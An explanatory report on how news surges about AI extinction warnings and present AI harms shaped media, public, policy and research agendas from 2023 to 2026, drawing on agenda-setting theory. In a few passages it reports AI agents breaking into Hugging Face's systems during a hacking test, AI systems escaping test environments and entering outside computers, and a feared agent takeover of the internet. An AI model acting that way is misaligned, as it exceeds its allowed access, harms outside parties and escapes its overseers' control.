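# How media attention has shifted AI risk agendas since 2023

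## The two camps and how attention to a risk can be measured

Since 2023, news coverage of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has risen in surges, periods of days or weeks with far more stories on a subject than usual. Open letters, resignations and statements by famous researchers set off many of them, beginning with the warnings in spring 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. People who work on AI disagree about what the surges did. Some hold that attention to extinction drew attention away from harms AI already causes. Others think that worry about one AI risk increases worry about the rest, or has little effect on it. The dispute is about agendas, meaning the problems that a newsroom, public, government, funder or research field treats as most pressing at a given time.

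### Near-term harms work and catastrophic risk work

Near-term harms work is research, advocacy and policy on harms AI already causes, such as bias, fraud, surveillance, job loss and harm to children. Two of its best-known figures are Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their joint 2018 study showed that commercial face-analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Much of the field grew out of similar tests of systems already in use, and it has had its own academic conferences since 2018.

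Catastrophic risk work is research, advocacy and policy on the risk that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the main public warnings of 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, became the most famous scientist to voice the concern. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more capable than themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from scoring well without doing the intended task, and how people can supervise work they cannot fully check.

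According to Roytburg and Miller, the camps also explain failure differently. Catastrophic risk researchers often look for a badly specified objective inside the system, while near-term harms researchers look at the institutions that build and use the system and the inequalities already present in its data.

Many researchers work on both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller used a list of keywords for each field to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, 27% had published only on safety and 22% only on ethics. This measure of mixing is generous, because a single keyword from the other list makes a paper mixed. Even so, only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

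Open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the relationship between the two camps as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. They had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other camp. About 95% did not engage at all, and only 32 papers (about 1%) aimed to confront or discredit the other camp.

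The names of the camps are disputed. Writers commonly use "AI ethics" for work on near-term harms and "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risks, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses these terms only "for the sake of convenience" and notes that some people treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values, as a third camp. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, objects that the scope of "safety" determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias, and argues that racism against Black people is catastrophic too. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues, on philosophical grounds, against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms.

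The label "near-term" is also problematic. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A biased algorithm in use today is near-term in one sense, but long-term in another if it entrenches inequality for generations, as it might. The labels have also led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, critics replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. The working distinction here is between harm that is already happening and catastrophe that has not happened, regardless of when anyone expects it.

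### How issues rise, fall and compete

The founding result in the study of agendas comes from Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They proposed that people learn "how much importance to attach" to an issue from the amount of information in a news story and the story's position. They tested this by comparing the media prominence of five issues in the 1968 US presidential campaign with the importance voters gave them. According to McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, most later comparisons of this kind have produced correlations of +0.50 or better, where +1 is a perfect match.

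Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that media coverage matters especially for new technologies, which ordinary citizens have little personal experience with. This applies most to human extinction, which nobody has experienced, and less to a scam call or a chatbot in a child's classroom.

Coverage also fades. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an attention cycle of five stages:

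1. A bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, brings sudden alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. By then some newer issue is usually entering the second stage and drawing attention to itself.
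5. The problem, often unsolved, settles into a long period of lower attention with occasional revivals.

Institutions created near the peak of public attention to an issue usually outlast that attention. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the 1960s War on Poverty that survived after poverty had faded as a central public issue. A short surge in AI coverage could therefore have a lasting effect on a government or a grant programme, and a count of news stories alone would not show that effect.

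Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. He considered it likely for problems that hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack intrinsic excitement. Algorithmic bias fits that description fairly well, but extinction fits it poorly because it would affect everyone and is not a dull subject. There is therefore less reason to assume that interest in extinction will decline as Downs described.

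In Downs's fourth stage, a newer issue takes attention from the older one. Zhu (1992) built a theory on this competition in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. Zhu argued that each part of the public agenda has a limited carrying capacity, so the process is zero-sum and "the rise of one issue results in the fall of another". An American network newscast of the time, for example, had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. More channels could add more news, but Zhu saw the audience as the tighter limit, because people named no more than four or five important issues on average even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

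Zhu wrote the idea as an equation for the change in public concern about an issue from one period to the next:

ΔP = b Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c Σ(Nᵢ × P)

P is the percentage of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and M is the amount of news about it. Qᵢ and Nᵢ are the same quantities for each competing issue, and every value on the right side of the equation comes from the previous period. The first sum measures recruitment, in which people who had been worried about something else switch to this issue because of news about it. The second measures defection, in which people leave this issue because of news about others. The constants b and c set the strength of recruitment and defection, respectively.

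Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of polls and news from 1990 and 1991. News about the deficit drew concern away from the war, and news about the war drew concern away from the deficit. But news about either one raised concern about the recession, and Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about damage to the economy. He counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant, and the three issues together made up only about 40% of what the public named. The test supports competition as a common pattern, but only weakly supports it as a general law.

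Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, returned to the question using Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. They found that the American public's agenda was essentially competitive and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Some of the competition may come from the poll question, which asks for the most important problem, so anyone who gives one answer leaves out the others. Cooperation was more likely among issues involving postmaterialist values, broadly those concerning quality of life and self-expression rather than economic and physical security.

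These studies mostly compare broad subjects, such as a war and a recession, whereas bias and extinction are both risks of AI. Evidence on closely related issues is more mixed. Zhu cited a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or reinforced it. *Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) found that environmental news, which covers many concerns, focused increasingly on climate change.

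### Three predictions for a week of warnings

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or most people. If one dominates the news for a week, it could affect coverage of present harms in three ways.

Displacement means one camp gains attention or money that the other would otherwise have had. If this happens, reporters publish fewer stories about bias, fraud or surveillance than they would have without the warning. The usual argument that displacement occurs is that attention is finite.

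Complementarity means that attention to one AI risk raises attention to others. An editor who has just run a piece on extinction might assign a reporter to AI full time, or an interviewer might ask someone warning of extinction about job losses. More stories about present harms then appear than would have otherwise. Zhu's finding about the recession is an example of this.

If attention to one camp's risks is independent of attention to the other's, the warning does not affect coverage of present harms, which instead responds to events such as a wrongful arrest or a lawsuit against a chatbot company.

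All three predictions involve a comparison with the same week without the warning, which nobody can observe. The week before is a poor substitute because a product launch or an election may have changed the news in the meantime. Even in a crowded news week, extinction stories could take space from sport or coverage of new AI products without reducing coverage of present harms. The effects could also differ over time, with less coverage of present harms during the surge and more in the months after it.

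### Volume and share

Volume is the number of items on a subject, and share is that number as a fraction of all items on AI. The two can move in opposite directions. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Stories per week (invented) | Before the warning | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| All AI stories | 100 | 300 |
| Extinction | 5 (5%) | 45 (15%) |
| Present harms | 40 (40%) | 100 (33%) |
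| Other AI stories | 55 (55%) | 155 (52%) |

Present harms gain 60 stories a week while their share falls from 40% to 33%. A critic could correctly cite the table to say that they lost ground to extinction, as could a defender of the warning to say that they have never had so much coverage.

Neither figure shows whether the warning displaced coverage of present harms. If a new product would have tripled AI coverage without the warning, with the shares unchanged, present harms would have had 120 stories, so the actual 100 is a loss of 20. If total coverage would have stayed at 100 stories without the warning, present harms would have had 40, so the warning added 60. Which is right depends on what caused total coverage to rise.

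The same arithmetic applies to research. The ten conferences in Silva's study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, nearly three times as many. A topic could lose almost two thirds of its share over those years and still have as many papers as before.

Researchers usually get such figures by content analysis, in which people or software sort many texts into defined categories and count them. The results can depend on which texts researchers include and what they count. Allaham and colleagues began with links to 1.2 million online articles and narrowed them to 163,314 from national news sites with a political-bias rating. Because of paywalls and missing pages, they could retrieve the text of only 42,853. A language model then summarised 47,731 negative impacts of AI from 16,312 of those articles. Since one article can describe several impacts, a risk's share of impacts may differ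 from its share of articles.

The choice of categories matters as much as the choice of units. Silva had a language model assign each paper to a single class, using written definitions of safety and ethics that Silva called the main design decision of the study. A paper about both subjects therefore counts towards only one. Conference counts will also tend to understate catastrophic risk research because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, it has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it and often appears in preprints and blog posts.

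### Five agendas, and the problem of cause

Attention can shift on one agenda and stay put on another. Five of them bear on the two camps:

- the news agenda, which researchers measure by counting stories;
- the public agenda, which they measure with polls and experiments;
- the government agenda, visible in laws, summits and public programmes;
- the funders' agenda, visible in grant records;
- the researchers' agenda, visible in publications.

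Zhu's list covered interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers and policy as a whole, but left out private funders and scientists. The limits on the five agendas differ. A front page has a fixed number of slots, which fits the zero-sum theory. A foundation can raise its budget or attract new donors, and conferences have been able to accept far more papers than they once did. Evidence that one risk displaces another in the news therefore doesn't show that the same happens in grants.

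Much of the evidence on governments and funders consists of decisions that followed surges in coverage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity in the US government peaked either during the period of greatest public concern about an issue or immediately afterwards. This pattern is what one would expect if public pressure moves governments, but also if the same event alarms voters and officials at once.

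If a government announces an AI law three weeks after an extinction warning, the release of a powerful new model may have prompted both. Officials may also have spent two years drafting the law, in which case the warning came too late to shape much of it. Or the law may have affected coverage of the warning, if journalists gave it more space because they knew that legislation was coming. And when warnings and decisions are both frequent, some decision will come soon after almost any warning by chance.

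Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the warning, or internal records in which officials gave the warning as their reason. For public opinion, researchers can randomly assign people to read about extinction or something else, then compare how worried each group is about present harms.

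## The surges in coverage, from March 2023 to September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. The company's chatbot, ChatGPT, was less than four months old and already had many millions of users, so the warnings that followed had a large audience. Over the next three and a half years, some surges in coverage began with a scientist's warning and others with a lawsuit, a batch of fake images or a forecast of job losses. Several overlapped.

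### Spring 2023: two letters and a resignation

In the last week of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the total later passed 30,000. Besides loss of control, the letter raised the prospect of machines spreading propaganda and automating away jobs.

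Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger. In an article for *Time* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction at a televised briefing.

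Other AI stories broke in the same few days, so a jump in AI coverage that week does not measure the response to the letter alone. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

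On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton revealed that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He also said he no longer believed that general AI was decades away. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike the next day, and their demands included limits on the use of AI. The strike lasted 148 days and gave reporters a reason to return to AI and jobs throughout the summer.

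On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign. In March, the signatories had mostly been asking AI companies to stop, but now the companies' own leaders were warning that the technology might kill everyone.

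The pause letter, Hinton's interview and the statement followed one another about a month apart. AI safety campaigners have cited a median life of seven days for even the biggest news stories as a reason to keep seeking new coverage. If that figure is roughly right, coverage of each event would have faded before the next. The spring seemed like one long surge because new events kept prompting coverage, including Senate testimony in mid-May by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

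In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) argued that Hinton's warning had to succeed on its own merits, because AI was then "mostly a story of astonishment" and there was no public backlash for the warning to join. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. Lichtenberg thought that much of the public saw this crisis as an internal company matter.

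### 2024: fake images, a resignation and a lawsuit

The first large surge of 2024 concerned sexual deepfakes. In late January, users of the social network X spread AI-generated pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift. *The Verge* reported that one post stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Reporters were already writing about AI fakery because, a few days earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

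Schoolgirls in Spain and New Jersey had suffered the same abuse months earlier, and their cases had made national news. Swift's fame made the problem an international story within a day. Famous names therefore mattered to coverage of present harms as well as extinction, though Swift was the victim rather than the person giving the warning.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote on X on 17 May that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. The single Swift image drew more than seven times as many, although many of its viewers were seeing the abuse itself, not a report about it.

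News about OpenAI continued after the resignations, but it soon turned to ChatGPT's voice and employment contracts, which have little to do with extinction. Three days after Leike's post, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused the company of giving ChatGPT a voice very like hers. Reporters also revealed that departing staff could lose their equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI, and the company dropped the practice. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection for staff who speak about risks.

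On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. *The New York Times* published a long account the next day. Hinton had won a Nobel Prize two weeks earlier, so both camps had a prominent story that month.

A lawsuit stays in the news longer than an open letter because each filing, ruling and settlement can prompt new coverage. Garcia's case returned to the news in May 2025, when a federal judge let it proceed, and again in January 2026, when Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families.

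### 2025: chatbots, jobs and superintelligence

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced on 27 January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. He called the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks, a "very risky gamble", as Fortune (2025) reported. His warning had to compete with other news about the race, because on the same day investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by wiping almost $600 billion off the value of the chipmaker Nvidia.

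*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, also came out at a bad time for publicity, on 3 April 2025, the day after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings it goes on to kill humanity. The scenario's audience grew over weeks through podcasts and online argument, and in May Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. A count of stories in the days after publication would miss most of that influence.

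Job losses became a bigger story at the end of May, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Amodei had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. Coverage of someone who has warned about both risks can help both camps, or it can focus attention on company leaders whatever the subject.

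In August 2025, attention turned to children and chatbots:

- On 14 August, Reuters revealed internal guidelines at Meta that had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.
- On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They said that ChatGPT had become his confidant and had helped him plan his death.
- On 11 September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected young people who used chatbots as companions.
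- On 16 September, bereaved parents, including Garcia and Adam Raine's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the day of that hearing. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. It became a *New York Times* bestseller and drew reviews and interviews for several weeks. The two stories therefore peaked together, so it is hard to tell from September 2025 whether one displaced the other.

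The Future of Life Institute published another open letter on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. According to PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond*, more than 32,000 people signed, including Wozniak and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. The organisers had recruited well beyond computer science this time, and members of the British royal family also signed.

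Present harms were back in the headlines within a week. On 27 October, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The next day, Amazon announced cuts of about 14,000 corporate jobs. Many reports linked the cuts to AI, although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, later attributed them to company culture. On 6 November, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI over suicides and mental breakdowns.

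### January to August 2026

The year began with a second large surge in coverage of sexual deepfakes. Around New Year, users of X discovered that Grok, its built-in chatbot, would undress women in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The story ran for most of January as Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation and X restricted the feature in stages.

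Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, which were already familiar.

Two weeks later, several resignations raised concerns from both camps. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left on 9 February with a letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, arguing in *The New York Times* that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a week. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* presented them as one story about commercial pressure on safety, although Hitzig's complaint was about privacy and manipulation by a product already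 in use.

According to Lichtenberg, Sharma's post about resigning as a safety researcher reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. In the same week, *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay on X by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, drew tens of millions of views. Shumer's main warning was that AI would soon do to other office workers' jobs what it had already done to programmers' jobs.

Coverage of data centres followed a different course because the complaint was local. No single announcement set off the surge, and it had no obvious end. Residents objected to the effect on electricity bills, water and land, and each planning dispute produced its own coverage. Lichtenberg reports that trackers at Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all showed American opinion shifting in February and March 2026, from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. The research project Data Center Watch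 counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Extinction warnings had previously depended on arguments about future systems, but the break-in gave reporters an actual, if small, case of AI doing damage that nobody had asked for.

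### September 2026: the Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for the last few months, at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his further claim that senior people softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private.

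Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such criticism until then, because most departing researchers had criticised OpenAI.

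Anthropic's official response was more guarded. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development.

The story moved to television and the wire services within a day. PBS News Hour ran a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), on 9 September, and Huamani covered the story for the Associated Press. Coxon gave interviews to Axios, *Wired* and *Time*. He had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, a day after his posts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Republican and Democratic politicians responded within about 48 hours.

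The resignation drew far more views than any earlier one. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) put the main post at over 115 million views on 9 September, and Fortune (2026) put it at over 150 million the next day. *I Agree With Jacob*, on the software developer's blog paddo (2026), gave a figure of 169 million for the morning of 13 September, which is consistent with the earlier counts.

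| Post on X | Subject | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | Sexual deepfakes | Over 45 million in about 17 hours |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Safety at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | AI and other crises | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Extinction | Over 150 million in about two days |

X counts a view each time a post appears to a user, so one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg therefore overstated the case in saying that "over 100 million accounts" had shown an openness to the warning. A view also doesn't establish openness, since a person can scroll past a post or look at it in disbelief.

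The successive counts give a rough idea of how quickly interest faded. If paddo's total is right, about two thirds of the views up to 13 September came by the time of Axios's report on the first full day, and nearly nine tenths came by 10 September. Growth clearly slowed, from more than 100 million views in a day to well under 10 million, though the exact rate is uncertain because the counts are minimum figures taken at different hours. Press coverage lasted longer than the surge on X, partly because Coxon's former employer gave reporters a new subject.

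### Amodei's reply

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation. The essay argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

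His plan had three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

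Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since the pause letter of 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from a pause. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this account, new models and incidents changed his mind, so the essay was not only an answer to Coxon. The timing suggests that the resignation affected when he published, but the essay does not establish this.

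Amodei repeated the message in interviews. He told CBS News that AI's exponential progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and CBS News used those words in its headline (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). On 13 September, according to paddo, he told CNN: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

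Altman and Musk both welcomed the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in the terms of any slowdown, whether or not Amodei was sincere.

### Why this warning spread

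Coxon's message travelled much further than similar ones. He told *Wired* that this was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, made a similar case in his newsletter Interconnects. He thought that the Hugging Face incident and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive to such warnings.

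Lichtenberg linked the spread of Coxon's post to data centres. People who were already angry about electricity prices may have been more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. If so, anger about a present harm helped an extinction warning spread, which would be a case of complementarity. The only evidence is that opposition to data centres rose before the post spread, but the hacking incidents also happened in those months. Nobody has shown that the people who shared the post also objected to data centres.

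Lichtenberg and Paddo also differed on what kind of chain reaction took place. Lichtenberg suggested an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. Paddo preferred "preference cascade", in which people disclose a belief they had kept to themselves once they see others do so. If Paddo is right, the replies from Hubinger and his colleagues were new evidence about what Anthropic's staff think, whereas repetition in an availability cascade adds no evidence. Both could have happened, with insiders disclosing their views and millions of strangers then repeating them. Neither would show that the staff's fears are correct, since Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate.

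### Embargoes and publicists

Gizmodo and Lambert both report that Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, and paddo writes that the newspaper's story appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's posts. Three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo interpreted this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist receives a story early and agrees not to publish it until a set time.

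Lambert guessed that Coxon had also told AI safety groups about his plan and asked them to publicize it. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which added to the impression of a campaign. Lambert called it "opportunistic media coordination" and rejected the idea of a conspiracy, because nobody involved seemed to have expected the post to spread so far.

A more serious accusation followed on 25 September. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, wrote on the conservative site RedState that a public relations firm had been at work while Coxon denied having outside help. The exclusive is well attested, but the evidence for the firm's role is weaker. If the firm was working for Coxon before he posted, his denial was misleading, and readers would have less reason to trust his account of how the story came out.

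A press arrangement would not affect Coxon's main claim, that people at AI companies privately believe AI could kill everyone, which several of them confirmed under their own names. It also would not change the evidence about whether AI could do so. Coxon's finances give little support to the suspicion that he was advertising for Anthropic, since he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He did gain fame and, as Gizmodo remarked, a wider choice of future jobs.

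Planned publicity has been part of the extinction warnings for years. When CAIS, the organisation behind the 2023 statement, hired John Sherman as director of public engagement in May 2025, it announced video advertisements, work with influencers and "targeted print and media placements". Open letters are also planned media events, because the organisers collect famous signatures beforehand and choose the release date. Consumer groups also use a surge in coverage once it has begun. After Coxon's posts, Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* linked his warning to recent cases of AI systems entering outside computers.

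The planning matters more for interpreting the size of a surge. If ten stories appear on the same morning because of one embargo, ten editors have not independently decided that a risk has become important. Companies produce the same effect by timing their announcements, and paddo noted that Amodei's essay also had a coordinated launch, with four chief executives in one news cycle.

Lawyers and campaigners for people harmed by AI plan their publicity too. *The New York Times* had its account of Adam Raine's death ready on the day his parents sued, after its reporter interviewed the family and read his conversations with ChatGPT. This preparation is no reason to doubt the parents, because their case depends on what the chatbot wrote to their son.

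## The case that extinction warnings took attention from present harms

Within days of the extinction statement of May 2023, people who worked on AI's present harms objected that it would draw attention away from those harms. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told the news site Context that other researchers had been "piling up the receipts" on existing harms for years, and that doomsday predictions now overshadowed their work. She called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that served to "hijack attention" from what regulation needed to fix. She also rejected their premise, telling a Berlin audience that there was no evidence AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence" or ever would be (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*).

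Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems for bias, said that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini said more specifically that minimising existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She objected to ranking one risk above another, not to every mention of extinction, and researchers can test her claim against grant records and laws.

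The journal Nature took the same side in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It said such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, explained in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that this matters because most people in the technology industry don't have to worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will deny them a job or a loan.

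These critics mostly did not measure the danger they described. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) observed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that scepticism about extinction risk had received wide media coverage but little rigorous analysis.

### The finite-attention argument

The fullest account of how the distraction would work came in July 2023 from three Montreal academics and a vice president of Google. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, argued roughly as follows:

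1. People and institutions have finite attention. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose.
2. People take cues from one another about where to look, so public attention gathers on a few subjects.
3. Extinction is so severe in theory that it attracts more than its due and distorts priorities.
4. Making it a global priority therefore leaves less for surveillance, bias, job loss and other existing harms.

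The best-supported claim is that attention is finite. Zhu's research on competing issues is based on it, and even some people who worry about extinction accept it. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, which defends discussion of extinction, grants that "Humans have only so much attention they can pay to AI". Money and research are less strictly limited.

There is also good evidence that people take cues about what matters, at least from the news. McCombs reported correlations between media coverage and public priorities, as one would expect if they do. Whittaker described a more emotional version of this to Fast Company Middle East, comparing AI fears to children telling ghost stories until "suddenly everybody is terrified".

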